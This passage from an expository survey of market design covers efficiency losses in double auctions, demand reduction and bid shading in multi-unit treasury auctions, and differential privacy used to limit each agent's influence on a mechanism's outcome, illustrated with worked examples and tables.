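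The fraction of the gains from trade that is lost is O(1/*m*²) because the total loss is O(1/*m*) while the total gains grow in proportion to *m*. Buyers shade their offers below their values by an amount of order 1/*m*. The number of traders with values near the price grows in proportion to *m*, so only a bounded number have values within a gap of that size. Each lost trade was worth at most about the width of the gap, or the buyer and seller would have traded despite the shading, so the total loss is O(1/*m*).

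When values are evenly spread and *m* is large, buyers near the market price shade their bids by about 1/(2*m*). This prevents an average of a quarter of one trade, regardless of the number of traders, and each prevented trade would have been worth about 1/(4*m*). The total loss is therefore about 1/(16*m*), which goes to zero as *m* grows. Total gains are about *m*/4, so the lost share is about 1/(4*m*²).

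The choice of *k* hardly affects this calculation. With *k* = 1/2, buyers shade their bids about half as much as before and sellers raise their asks by about the same amount, so the gap between the two sides stays about as wide.

These approximations are good even in small markets. The table shows the losses that Satterthwaite and Williams computed for evenly spread values, along with the shading their formula implies. The last two columns show alternatives to the auction.

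| Traders on each side | Shading at value 0.9 | Gains lost in the *k* = 1 auction | Lost under the best possible mechanism | Lost with a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.75% | 0.69% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.42% | 0.39% | 14.6% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.26% | 0.25% | 13.5% |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.18% | 0.17% | 12.6% |

With one trader on each side, 25% of the potential gains from trade would be lost, so most of the improvement comes from adding the first few traders. With twelve on each side, buyers still bid more than 7% below their values, but traders realize almost all the gains because only the least valuable trades may fail to occur.

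Peter Cramton objected in 1984 that these losses would make traders want to reopen the market after the auction. Offers in equilibrium reveal values, so everyone can work out whether worthwhile trades remain. Traders who expect the market to reopen then have a reason to bid differently. Satterthwaite and Williams reply that the objection loses its force in large markets, where the gains left over are tiny.

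### How good a rule could be

The "best possible mechanism" in the table comes from Gresik and Satterthwaite. They look for the rule that maximises the expected gains from trade, given that honest reporting must be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, payments must balance and no trader can expect to lose by taking part. Their solution replaces each trader's value with a *virtual value*, which is lower than the true value for buyers and higher for sellers, and allocates the items to the traders with the highest virtual values. When values are spread evenly, this amounts to lowering every buyer's report by the same amount before ranking the traders. The reduction is 1/4 with one buyer and one seller, which matches Chatterjee and Samuelson's threshold for trade, and it shrinks as the market grows.

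Gresik and Satterthwaite proved that this mechanism's relative loss is at most of order (ln *m*)/*m*² if the numbers of buyers and sellers grow in proportion. This was the first evidence of nearly quadratic convergence, but the mechanism is impractical because its adjustment to each trader's value depends on the exact distributions of values. Gresik and Satterthwaite remarked that it is hard even to imagine an institution whose rules changed with those distributions, and they conjectured that realistic auctions might do about as well. Rustichini and colleagues proved a theorem that confirmed this conjecture. Their theorem also removes the logarithm from the bound, since the best mechanism can't lose more than an auction that meets the same constraints.

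The simplest way to make everyone honest is to fix the price in advance. The designer sets it to an estimate of the price in an infinitely large market, which is 0.5 when values are spread evenly. If the numbers of willing buyers and sellers differ, a lottery decides who on the larger side trades. No report can affect the price, so honesty is optimal whatever the others do. But the two numbers typically differ by something of the order of √*m*, and the lottery is as likely to turn away a buyer who values the item at 1 as one who values it at 0.51. The share of the possible gains from trade that is lost is about 1/√(π*m*), and it is 5.2% with a hundred traders on each side.

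A designer with outside money could achieve both honesty and full efficiency. As the *k* = 0 and *k* = 1 auctions show, buyers are honest if they pay *L* and sellers are honest if they receive *H*. The designer would then cover the difference between *H* and *L* on every trade. With evenly spread values, the average total subsidy is *m*/(4*m* + 2), which is 1/*m* of the total gains from trade. It is 1/6 for one buyer and one seller, as Myerson and Satterthwaite found, and never exceeds 1/4.

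Preston McAfee's 1992 auction is strategy-proof and needs no subsidy. It ranks buyers from the highest bid down and sellers from the lowest ask up, then counts the pairs in which the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask. Suppose the buyers bid 10, 8 and 6 and the sellers ask 3, 5 and 9, giving two such pairs. The auctioneer takes the midpoint of the next pair's bid and ask, (6 + 9)/2 = 7.50. The second buyer and seller would both accept this price, so both pairs trade at it. If the third seller had asked 13 instead, the midpoint would be 9.50, which the second buyer would refuse. The second pair would then not trade, and its bid and ask would set the prices for the first pair. The first buyer would pay 8, the first seller would receive 5, and the auctioneer would keep 3. In both cases, no trader's own bid or ask sets the price that trader pays or receives.

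An earlier version of Rustichini and colleagues' article, Rustichini (1992), gives a loss of O(1/*m*) for mechanisms with separate prices for buyers and sellers, and O(1/√*m*) for a fixed price. For McAfee's auction, O(1/*m*) is the right rate if the auctioneer's revenue counts as lost. In a large market with evenly spread values, the auction cancels one trade about half the time. The cancelled trades are worth about 2/*m*² of the total gains, while the auctioneer's revenue is about 1/*m* of them. With a hundred traders on each side, the traders lose about 1% of the gains, almost all of it to the auctioneer and 0.02% to missed trades. If the auctioneer is a public body that can put the money to good use, McAfee's auction is nearly as efficient as the *k*-double auction, which loses about 0.0025%. Later mechanisms extend the idea to traders who want several units, again without running a deficit.

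Satterthwaite and Williams (2002), in *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, show that no mechanism they consider has a worst-case loss that shrinks faster than 1/*m*², the rate the *k*-double auction achieves. For each market size, they take the distributions of values under which a mechanism loses the largest share of the gains, and ask how fast this loss falls as the market grows. Computer scientists use the same method to compare algorithms. The comparison covers all mechanisms in which honesty is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, every trader expects not to lose by taking part, and the budget balances on average.

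Looking at the worst case is essential because, for example, a fixed price of 1/2 loses nothing in a market of any size if every buyer's value is above 2/3 and every seller's is below 1/3. Under the theorem, another mechanism could still do better in small markets, so Satterthwaite and Williams compared the auction with the best possible mechanism for a variety of distributions and two, four and eight traders on each side. The auction's loss was at most marginally larger.

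### Traders who differ and values that move together

These results assume that values are independent and that traders on the same side of the market look alike. But real traders' values often move together. When a new use for copper appears, every manufacturer wants more of it, so a buyer whose own value is high can infer that other buyers' values are probably high too.

When traders' values are correlated, it is hard even to show that a reasonable equilibrium exists. A buyer's bid might not rise with her value, because a higher value also changes her beliefs about her rivals' bids. Fudenberg, Mobius and Szeidl (2004), in *Existence of Equilibrium in Large Double Auctions*, show that this problem disappears in large markets. These beliefs matter only because they change the chance that her bid affects the outcome. Their effect is proportional to how much she shades her bid, which is very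 little in a large market, so the direct effect of valuing the item more is larger. They prove that if traders' values are independent given some common factor, every large enough *k*-double auction has an equilibrium in which bids rise with values and lie within order 1/*N* of them, where *N* is the total number of traders. The result requires the shares of buyers and sellers to both stay above some minimum as the market grows.

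Cripps and Swinkels (2006), in *Efficiency of large double auctions*, use a much more general model. Traders' values may follow different distributions and be correlated, traders may own or want several units, and the set of participants may be random. They require only what they call "a little independence". Roughly, everyone else's values may reveal a lot about a trader's own value, but they must leave some minimum amount of uncertainty about it, which can't vanish as the market grows. Values that consist of a common factor plus some individual variation can satisfy this condition.

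Under this condition, all nontrivial equilibria are asymptotically efficient, and the efficiency loss shrinks at the rate 1/*n*^(2−α) for any α above zero, where *n* measures the size of the market. This is almost the quadratic rate, 1/*n*². With α = 0.1, making the market ten times larger cuts the bound on the loss by a factor of about 79, compared with 100 at the quadratic rate.

The word "nontrivial" excludes equilibria in which nobody trades. If values lie between 0 and 1, for example, all buyers may bid 0 and all sellers ask 1. As in the exchange economy, a larger market does not remove this equilibrium. Satterthwaite and Williams rule it out by assuming that sellers report honestly, which is in their interest if there is any chance of a sale.

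Cripps and Swinkels compute no examples, so they do not show how many traders it takes for the rate to appear. Satterthwaite and colleagues partly answer this with a simpler model. Each trader's value is the sum of a market-wide level, about which traders have no prior information, and an individual term. Whatever her own value, a trader then has the same beliefs about how others' values compare with hers. It is therefore natural for buyers to bid a constant amount below their values, and this amount can be computed. Shading again shrinks like 1/*m* and the lost share of gains like 1/*m*², including in examples with only two, four, eight and sixteen traders on each side. They also study interdependent values, mostly by computation, but the published version, Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2022), *Price discovery using a double auction*, covers only private values.

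One of their examples uses the Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are so common that the average does not exist. With one buyer and one seller, the *k* = 1 auction has no equilibrium. Whatever the buyer bids, she would do better to bid less, because the saving on the price outweighs the risk of losing the sale. But once each side has at least two traders, an equilibrium exists and the usual results hold.

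In this model, the price in a finite market also differs from the infinite-market price for two reasons. The traders are only a sample, which causes a chance error that shrinks like 1/√*m*, and shading adds an error of only O(1/*m*). In the earlier example with evenly spread values and a hundred traders on each side, shading lowers the price by about 0.0025, while chance typically moves it by about 0.035 in either direction. An observer would therefore learn little more about market conditions from the price if everyone reported truthfully.

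In theory, correlation between traders' values lets a designer achieve full efficiency even in small markets. *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2014) compares the *k* = 1 auction with a mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium and every worthwhile trade takes place. The mechanism's payments depend on what traders believe about one another's values, as in the mechanisms of Crémer and McLean. Traders can end up worse off than if they had not taken part, and the mechanism may run a deficit. These drawbacks seem hard to justify when the auction already loses so little efficiency with a handful of traders.

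### Laboratory markets

People in experiments do not bid quite as these models predict. Satterthwaite and colleagues cite two tests of the convergence results, by John Kagel and William Vogt (1993) and by Timothy Cason and Daniel Friedman (1997). Cason and Friedman gave subjects new random values and costs in each round of a sealed-bid double auction, and compared different pricing rules. Subjects adjusted to the pricing rule less than they would in equilibrium. Their offers were also closer to their true values than predicted, especially once they had experience, yet they realised a smaller share of the gains from trade than predicted.

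Scattered errors probably explain this combination, which looks odd because honest offers should lead to efficient trade. If all the buyers bid below their values by a similar amount, their bids still rank them correctly, and only a few marginal trades are lost. Random errors scramble the ranking, so an item can go to a buyer who values it less than one who was outbid. The theoretical losses of a fraction of a percent come from strategic behaviour alone, and a real market with a dozen traders on each side could easily lose more to error.

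High efficiency is weak evidence about how people bid. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated markets in which traders could make and accept offers at any time. Their computer traders made random offers, subject only to a rule against trading at a loss, and still captured nearly all the gains from trade. To find out whether shading shrinks as markets grow, researchers have to compare traders' offers with their values.

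Competition may also need fewer traders than the convergence theorems suggest. The blog post *New Double Auction Paper* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2022) presents an article by César Martinelli, Jianxin Wang and Weiwei Zheng on the minimal conditions for competitive behaviour. They use a game in which traders name prices and quantities for indivisible goods, as in many double auction experiments. All equilibria with active trade are competitive if and only if at least two buyers and two sellers are willing to trade at every competitive price. In their laboratory markets, this condition was enough to produce competitive results. The theorem assumes that traders know one another's values, so it leaves out the uncertainty that causes the losses in the table. A buyer has no reason to shade her bid if she knows that a rival would pay slightly more than the shaded amount.

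## Auctions of many identical units

The traders in the double auctions mostly wanted one unit each. Governments sell bonds to bidders who may want thousands of identical units. Such a bidder has an extra reason to shade her bids, because giving up one unit can lower the price of all the others she buys. The US Treasury auctioned 7.9 trillion dollars of debt in 2013 (Hortaçsu, Kastl and Zhang, 2017, *Bid Shading and Bidder Surplus in the U.S. Treasury Auction System*).

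Bidders in these auctions state how many units they would buy at various prices, and the seller accepts the highest bids until the units run out. In a *uniform-price auction*, all winners pay one market-clearing price, such as the highest losing bid. In a *pay-as-bid auction*, winners pay what they bid for each unit. Milton Friedman argued in 1960 that the US Treasury should switch from pay-as-bid to uniform pricing, because small bidders could then bid what the bonds were worth to them. The Treasury made the switch in 1998.

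### Asking for less to pay less

Suppose a seller has two units and charges the highest losing bid for each. Ann values a first unit at $10 and a second at $8. Ben wants only one unit, which he values at $6. If both bid their true values, Ann gets both units for $6 each and gains $6. If she bids for only one unit, no bid loses and the price is zero. She then gains $10, and Ben gets a unit that Ann values more than he does.

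Economists call this *demand reduction*. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) shows that uniform-price auctions are generically inefficient because bidders shade their bids by different amounts on different units, so the order of the bids no longer matches the order of the values. Bidders in pay-as-bid auctions also shade unevenly, with the same result.

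A large number of bidders doesn't always remove the incentive to lie. Azevedo and Budish describe an auction with two units for every bidder, in which Ann knows that each of the others will ask for two units at $100. She values each of two units at $150. If she also asks for two, demand equals supply and the price is $100. If she asks for one, a unit is left over and the price falls to zero. She earns $100 by reporting honestly and $150 by asking for one unit, so she gains $50 by lying, whether there are ten bidders or ten million. With ten million bidders, her lie reduces the seller's revenue by two billion dollars.

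Ann can lower the price even if she is unsure how much her rivals will pay, as long as she knows how many units they want. If each rival is equally likely to bid $100 or $200 for two units, she can still almost certainly bring the price down from $100 to zero.

Now suppose that each rival wants four units and values each at either $100 or $25, with equal chance, while supply is still two units per bidder. The price is $100 if at least about half of the rivals bid $100, and $25 otherwise. If Ann asks for one unit instead of two, the price changes only if the rivals split exactly evenly. The chance of an even split is 8% with 101 bidders and 0.8% with 10,001, the same as a voter's chance of being pivotal under majority rule. With 101 bidders, asking for one unit would now cost Ann about $79 on average, because she would usually give up a profitable unit without affecting the price.

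Uncertainty about demand or supply near the clearing price protects the auction, and larger numbers help only by magnifying that uncertainty. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues, 2015) gives another example, taken from Jeroen Swinkels, that makes the same point with entirely random values. There are as many units as bidders, and each bidder wants up to two. Each bidder's values are two random numbers between $2 and $3, the higher for her first unit and the lower for her second.

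In one equilibrium, every bidder bids her true value for a first unit and zero for a second, so the price is zero and the seller earns nothing. To win a second unit, a bidder would have to outbid somebody else's first bid. This would raise the price of both her units to at least $2, so she would pay at least $4 more for a unit worth at most $3. The units are worth an average of $2.67 to the bidders who win them, compared with about $2.75 if they went to the bidders who value them most. This 3% loss is the same in a market of any size.

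This is no longer an equilibrium if each bidder has a 1% chance of not showing up. A bidder who offers a cent for a second unit then gets one free whenever somebody is missing, and otherwise raises the price by only a cent. With a thousand bidders, somebody is almost certain to be missing. Everyone therefore wants to bid for a second unit, and competition for the spare units pushes the price towards $2.50 in a large market.

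Adding bidders now helps, because it makes the number of absentees harder to predict. Withholding a unit makes the price jump only if one particular number of bidders is absent. With 10,000 bidders, any given number of absentees has at most about a 4% chance, and with a million bidders, at most about 0.4%.

### Efficiency without solving for equilibrium

Small auctions of several units are hard to analyse because each bidder's bids face different competition. If Ann and Ben each want both of the two units for sale, Ann's higher bid competes with Ben's lower bid, and her lower bid competes with his higher one. Bidders may also draw their values from different distributions, and nobody knows how to compute the equilibria of such auctions in general.

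Swinkels (1999), in *Asymptotic Efficiency for Discriminatory Private Value Auctions*, proved that the equilibria of pay-as-bid auctions become arbitrarily close to efficient as the number of bidders grows, without computing those equilibria. The theorem requires private values, but bidders may want several units, differ in how their values are distributed, and use different strategies. Swinkels (2001), in *Efficiency of Large Private Value Auctions*, covers both pay-as-bid and uniform-price auctions and allows for uncertainty about total demand and supply.

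A simplified argument shows why efficiency is possible even if nobody can work out what the bids are. In a large auction, a bid wins if it beats a cutoff set by thousands of other bids. One bidder's own bids hardly affect that cutoff, and a given bid has nearly the same chance of winning whether it is for her first unit or her second. If values are independent, she also learns nothing about the cutoff from her own value. A bid of *b* therefore has nearly the same probability of winning, *G*(*b*), whoever makes it.

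Take two units, worth *v* to one bidder and *v*′ to another, with *v* greater than *v*′, and let *b* and *b*′ be the bids they choose in a pay-as-bid auction. Neither bidder would do better with the other's bid, so

(*v* − *b*)*G*(*b*) ≥ (*v* − *b*′)*G*(*b*′) and (*v*′ − *b*′)*G*(*b*′) ≥ (*v*′ − *b*)*G*(*b*).

Adding the two inequalities gives

(*v* − *v*′)(*G*(*b*) − *G*(*b*′)) ≥ 0.

The bid for the more valuable unit is therefore at least as likely to win, whatever *G* looks like, as long as *G* is the same for everyone. In a real auction, *G* is only approximately the same for everyone, so the allocation is only approximately efficient.

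In the simpler uniform-price case, a bidder can do no better than bid her values once uncertainty about demand or supply has made each bidder's influence on the price negligible. Baisa and Burkett (2016) note in *Large Multi-Unit Auctions with a Large Bidder* that Swinkels's analysis also implies that bidders and the seller are nearly indifferent between the two formats when every bidder is small.

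### Shading that never goes away

Bids in the two formats are nevertheless very different. Suppose that there are half as many units as bidders, each bidder wants one unit, and values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the symmetric equilibrium of the pay-as-bid auction, each bidder bids the average of the rival value she has to beat, taken over the cases in which it is below her own.

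In a pay-as-bid auction with one unit and two bidders, someone with a value of 0.9 bids 0.45. She bids 0.50 with 100 bidders and still bids 0.50 with a million, so the gap between her value and her bid falls from 0.45 to 0.40 and then stops shrinking. She knows that she can't move the clearing price, but she pays her own bid, so she bids no more than she needs to win. Someone with a value of 0.3, who will almost certainly lose, bids about 0.29 in the auction with 100 bidders.

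The allocation is still efficient, because a bidder with a higher value always bids more. Efficiency requires only that bids rank the bidders correctly, not that they be truthful, so the amount of shading is a poor guide to how well this auction allocates its units. The seller also earns about 0.5 per unit, as in a uniform-price auction where everybody bids truthfully.

Bidders still shade their bids because half of them win. If 100 people compete for a single unit instead, someone with a value of 0.9 bids 0.891, because some rival probably has a value only slightly below hers.

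But bidding well is still harder in a pay-as-bid auction. A bidder who values a unit at 0.9 and bids honestly would pay 0.9 when others are paying about 0.5. If she instead bid 0.4 because she wrongly expected that to be the cutoff, she would not get the unit. The pay-as-bid auction therefore fails Azevedo and Budish's test of strategy-proofness in the large, despite its efficiency in Swinkels's model. Nautz (1995), in *Optimal bidding in multi-unit auctions with many bidders*, derives the best bids of price-takers in both formats and favours uniform pricing for its simplicity as well as its efficiency.

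### When bidders disagree about the price

The argument for pay-as-bid efficiency needed all bidders to face the same odds. If their values are correlated, they may face different odds even in a very large auction. Jackson and Kremer (2006), in *The relevance of a choice of auction format in a competitive environment*, keep private values but drop independence. They show that when the number of units is proportional to the number of bidders, all equilibria of the uniform-price auction are efficient in the limit, while all equilibria of the pay-as-bid auction are inefficient.

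An example in *On the Concentration of Allocations and Comparisons of Auctions in Large Economies* (Jackson and Kremer, 2001), an earlier version of the paper, shows the source of the loss. There are as many units as bidders, and each bidder wants up to two. The strength of demand, *X*, is equally likely to be anything between 0.5 and 1, and nobody observes it. Each bidder's value for a first unit is equally likely to be anything between 0 and *X*. Suppose a second unit is worth half as much to her. In a large market, the efficient allocation then fills every request for a unit worth more than *X*/3, which gives two units to a third of the bidders, one to another third and none to the rest.

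Ann values a first unit at 0.3. Ben values a first unit at 0.6 and therefore a second at 0.3. An efficient auction must treat Ann's request for a first unit and Ben's request for a second alike. But Ben knows from his own value that *X* is at least 0.6, so the efficient cutoff is at least 0.2, while Ann must allow for a cutoff as low as 0.17. Ben therefore sees less chance of winning with a low bid, and he bids more than Ann for a unit worth the same to him. As a result, some bidders like Ben get a second unit while some bidders like Ann, who value a first unit slightly more than that, get nothing.

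Adding bidders doesn't help, because Ann and Ben still draw different conclusions from their own values. Uniform pricing avoids the problem, since a price-taker's best bid is her value whatever she believes about the price. Jackson and Kremer need some uncertainty about who will take part to make bidders price-takers, so they use Swinkels's assumption that each bidder may turn out to be inactive.

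Correlation doesn't always cause inefficiency. If each bidder wants only one unit, bidders with the same value also have the same information, and there is a symmetric equilibrium in which pay-as-bid allocates the units correctly. Both formats are also approximately efficient when there are very few units relative to bidders. The example shows that a loss persists but doesn't show that the loss is large.

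When each bidder wants one unit, a pay-as-bid auction can raise less revenue than a uniform-price auction, even if both allocate the units identically. Bidders with high values all bid the same amount, which is almost certain to win, so the seller gains less from strong demand. The ranking can reverse if bidders value a first unit far more than a second. They then bid high in the pay-as-bid auction to secure one unit, while competition for second units sets a lower price in the uniform-price auction.

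### Proving efficiency when truth is not an option

Sellers often auction several kinds of goods at once. A bidder may want a left shoe and a right shoe but place almost no value on either without the other. If the seller auctions the shoes separately, the bidder can't express this in her bids, so she can't report her values truthfully.

Feldman and colleagues show that large auctions of this kind can still be efficient. They use the *price of anarchy*, a measure from computer science, which is the ratio of the greatest possible total value to the total value in the worst equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means that every equilibrium is efficient. They assume that each kind of good is sold in a uniform-price auction, that values are independent, and that each bidder has a fixed chance of failing to arrive. The number of kinds of goods and the number of units of each that a bidder can use are fixed,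 while the supply of each kind grows with the number of bidders. Under these assumptions, the price of anarchy goes to 1, and the share of value lost in the worst equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*.

Like Swinkels's proof, this one avoids working out the bids. Let *W* be the total value in some equilibrium, *R* the total that bidders pay, and *W*\* the greatest possible total value. The proof uses what each bidder would get by bidding enough to win her bundle in the efficient allocation.

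1. If she could not affect prices, she would get that bundle at the current prices.
2. The efficient bundles together use no more than the available units, which cost *R* at those prices. The bidders' payoffs from these alternative bids would therefore add up to at least *W*\* − *R*.
3. In equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing her bids, so actual payoffs must add up to at least as much. They add up to *W* − *R*.

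Therefore *W* is at least *W*\*. But each bidder slightly influences prices, which accounts for the error of order 1/√*n*.

A bidder can't know her efficient bundle in advance, because it depends on who shows up. To bound her payoff, the proof considers a strategy in which she draws an imaginary list of arrivals at random and bids for the bundle that would be efficient for that list. Real bidders need not use this strategy, but the result requires them to be in equilibrium, which is a strong assumption for people bidding in many auctions at once.

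Random supply creates enough uncertainty to make a large uniform-price auction of a single good efficient, but it may not be enough when there are several goods. Bidders then can't tell which goods will be plentiful, and some bid on the wrong ones. Feldman and colleagues give an example in which this wastes a fixed share of the possible value, however large the market is.

A lack of influence doesn't lead to efficiency in every large game either. Suppose drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and one that takes *x* hours if a share *x* of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so everybody takes it and travels for an hour. If they split evenly, the average would be 45 minutes. This ratio of 4/3 is the worst possible for large populations when delays rise linearly with traffic, and Feldman and colleagues show that finite routing games approach this limit with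 an error of order 1/*n*. A bidder who takes a unit pays a price that reflects its value to others, but a driver pays nothing for the delay she causes other drivers, and the total of that delay doesn't shrink as their number grows.

### Evidence from treasury auctions

An auction can have many bidders without being large in the sense of these theorems. Baisa and Burkett add one large bidder to a continuum of small ones. For example, suppose the small bidders could together use a whole bond issue, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One fund could also use the whole issue, and values every bond at 0.8. An efficient auction would sell the fund 80% of the bonds. In a uniform-price auction, the small bidders bid their true values, but the fund does best by bidding 0.4, which gets it 40% of the bonds at half the efficient price.

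Baisa and Burkett prove that the large bidder prefers a pay-as-bid auction to a uniform-price one, because the small bidders shade their bids in it and she can buy more at any given price. Under fairly general conditions, the small bidders prefer uniform pricing. A government that consults mainly its biggest customers about auction rules may therefore hear mostly support for pay-as-bid pricing.

US Treasury auctions are closer to this model than to a market of negligible traders. Hortaçsu and colleagues studied 975 uniform-price auctions between July 2009 and October 2013, which sold $27.3 trillion of debt. The 17 to 21 *primary dealers*, banks and brokers that bid regularly and make markets in Treasury securities, took 46% to 76% of the competitive awards, depending on the type of security.

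These dealers bid lower prices than other bidders. The yields they bid, which rise as prices fall, were 3 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) above those of *indirect bidders*, the institutions that bid through a dealer. The dealers submitted 69% to 88% of all bids by quantity but won a smaller share of the quantity sold. Indirect bidders submitted 6% to 18% and won 17% to 38%.

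Low bids could mean that the dealers valued the securities less or that they were shading more. To separate the two, Hortaçsu and colleagues used the other bids to estimate how the clearing price would have responded to a change in each bidder's demand. They then worked out the values that would make each bidder's actual bids optimal. By this estimate, the dealers valued the securities more than other bidders did, but shaded enough to bid less.

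Bidders' surplus averaged about 3 basis points, most of it on notes, which have longer maturities than bills. Inefficient allocation cost about another 2. Redesigning the auction could therefore have saved the Treasury only about 5 basis points at most, and probably much less, since bidders need some surplus to take part. These figures fit the theory that small bidders have little reason to shade their bids and large ones have more, but they can't be used to test whether bidders behave optimally, because the estimates rest on the assumption that they do.

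Direct comparisons of the two formats are less conclusive. Before switching to uniform pricing, the Treasury tried it on two-year and five-year notes. Paul Malvey and Christine Archibald reported in 1998 that the difference in yields was not statistically significant, although uniform pricing spread the awards more widely and gave the top dealers a smaller share. Goldreich, in *Underpricing in Discriminatory and Uniform-Price Treasury Auctions*, compared auction prices with secondary-market prices at the same time. The Treasury sold for less than the market price under both formats, but the gap was about half as large under uniform pricing.

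Recent theory has made the case for uniform pricing less clear. In *A Case for Pay-as-Bid Auctions*, Pycia and Woodward (2026) find that when each format is designed as well as possible, pay-as-bid raises at least as much revenue as uniform pricing and may also produce higher welfare. Their formula for equilibrium bids applies when all bidders have the same information, so it doesn't cover the disagreement between Ann and Ben about the likely price. An earlier version, *Auctions of Homogeneous Goods* (Pycia and Woodward, 2020), also finds that the two formats produce the same revenue and welfare under assumptions that empirical researchers commonly make, so a study that relies on those assumptions is unlikely to show which format is better.

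## Mechanisms designed to limit every agent's influence

One bidder in a large auction has little influence only if the other bids or the supply are uncertain enough. A designer who doesn't want to depend on that uncertainty can make the mechanism choose partly at random. Computer scientists worked out how to do this while looking for ways to publish statistics without exposing the people in the data.

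### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced *differential privacy* in 2006. Let *t* and *t*′ be two lists of reports that differ only in what one agent says. A mechanism is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every outcome,

P(outcome | *t*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(outcome | *t*′).

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.05, one agent can raise the probability of an outcome by at most about 5% of its original value, so the outcome reveals little about any single report. The survey *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) describes a second, more surprising use of differential privacy, which is to keep mechanisms stable when one agent changes her report.

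Differential privacy is much stricter than a limit on average influence, as a majority vote among 10,001 people shows. If the other 10,000 flip fair coins, Ann's yes vote raises the chance of passage from 0.496 to 0.504. The ratio is 1.016, so on average the vote behaves as if ε were 0.016. But if the others split evenly, her vote raises the chance from 0 to 1, and no ε is large enough. Every deterministic rule that responds to reports fails in the same way, including the even-count rule, under which nobody has any influence on average. Differential privacy therefore protects a mechanism even from an agent who knows all the other reports.

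Leung and Lui (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, use *Bayesian differential privacy*, which averages over the other agents' types. Because the randomness comes from those types, the mechanism itself can always choose the best alternative. They think this may matter in presidential elections and kidney allocation, where deliberately risking a worse choice could be unethical. The approach requires assumptions about how types are distributed and a limit on how many agents lie.

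### The exponential mechanism

McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, showed how to choose well under the stricter definition. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has ten possible sites for a library. Each resident rates every site between 0 and 1, and the town wants a site with a high average rating. If it simply picked the highest, one resident could decide the matter whenever two sites were almost tied. The *exponential mechanism* instead chooses site *s* with probability proportional to

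exp(*n*ε*F*(*t*, *s*)/(2*d*)),

where *F*(*t*, *s*) is the objective, here the average rating. The number *d* measures the objective's *sensitivity*. One agent's report may change the value of *F* at any given site by at most *d*/*n*. For an average of ratings between 0 and 1, *d* is 1.

With ε = 0.05, the exponent is 250 times the average rating. A site whose average is 0.02 higher than another's is 148 times as likely to win, but a lead of 0.001 makes it only 1.28 times as likely. A resident who raises her rating of a site from 0 to 1 increases its average by 0.0001 and its weight by 2.5%.

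This rule is ε-differentially private. Changing one agent's report multiplies or divides each site's weight by at most *e*^(ε/2), so the total weight also changes by at most that factor. Each site's probability is its weight divided by the total, so it changes by at most a factor of *e*^ε.

Nissim and colleagues derive a limit on how much an agent can gain by lying. Her expected utility is the sum of her utility from each alternative times its probability, so a lie can raise it by at most a factor of *e*^ε. If her utility is between 0 and 1, she gains at most *e*^ε − 1, which is less than 2ε when ε is below 1. In the library example, that is less than 0.1. (A more careful calculation gives about ε/2, or 0.025.) The limit applies whatever the agent wants and whatever the others report. It also covers every way a lie could benefit her, so the argument no longer depends on premise 2, that lies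 benefit an agent only through the aggregate.

The mechanism also has to choose well when people are honest. A site whose average rating is δ below the best has at most *e*^(−*n*εδ/(2*d*)) times the weight of the best site. There are only ten sites, so the chance of choosing one that is more than 0.031 below the best is at most 0.4%. For a set of |*S*| alternatives, the same reasoning shows that the expected loss is at most

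(4*d*/(*n*ε)) ln(*n*ε|*S*|/(2*d*)).

The table applies both limits to the choice among ten sites.

| Residents | ε | Gain from lying is below | Expected loss is at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.249 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.018 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

For a given population size, the designer has to trade a smaller gain from lying against a larger loss of efficiency. A small ε leaves agents little to gain from lying, but it also makes the sites' chances nearly equal, so the choice makes little use of the reports. A larger population makes the tradeoff easier because the loss depends on *n* times ε, while the gain from lying depends on ε alone. If ε shrinks like 1/√*n*, both go to zero at about that rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

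Nissim and colleagues complain that McSherry and Talwar give no framework for choosing ε. Because the exponential mechanism makes every report nearly optimal, Nissim and colleagues propose choosing at random between it and another mechanism that penalizes lying.

Limiting every agent's influence even in the worst case makes a mechanism less reliable in close decisions. Suppose 10,001 people vote on a proposal and the mechanism scores each side by its share of the votes. With ε = 0.05, a proposal that is ahead by 100 votes still fails 8% of the time. The expected loss in satisfied voters is tiny, but people who lost despite having more votes would probably still object.

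McSherry and Talwar note that the guarantee extends to groups. If *k* agents coordinate their reports, they can change each probability by a factor of at most *e*^(*k*ε). In the town of a million with ε = 0.01, ten colluding residents gain at most about 0.11 each, but for a thousand the bound is too loose to meaningfully limit their influence.

### Why private goods need a weaker condition

A library has one location for everybody. When a mechanism instead allocates private goods, differential privacy becomes a problem because it also limits how much Ann's report can affect what she herself receives.

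*Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013) shows the problem in a setting with no scarcity. Suppose there is enough tea and coffee for everybody, and each person values one drink at 1 and the other at 0. With ε = 0.05, Ann's chance of getting tea can be only about 5% higher if she asks for tea than if she asks for coffee. However many people take part, the mechanism can give them the drink they like only about 51% of the time on average, which is hardly better than ignoring their requests.

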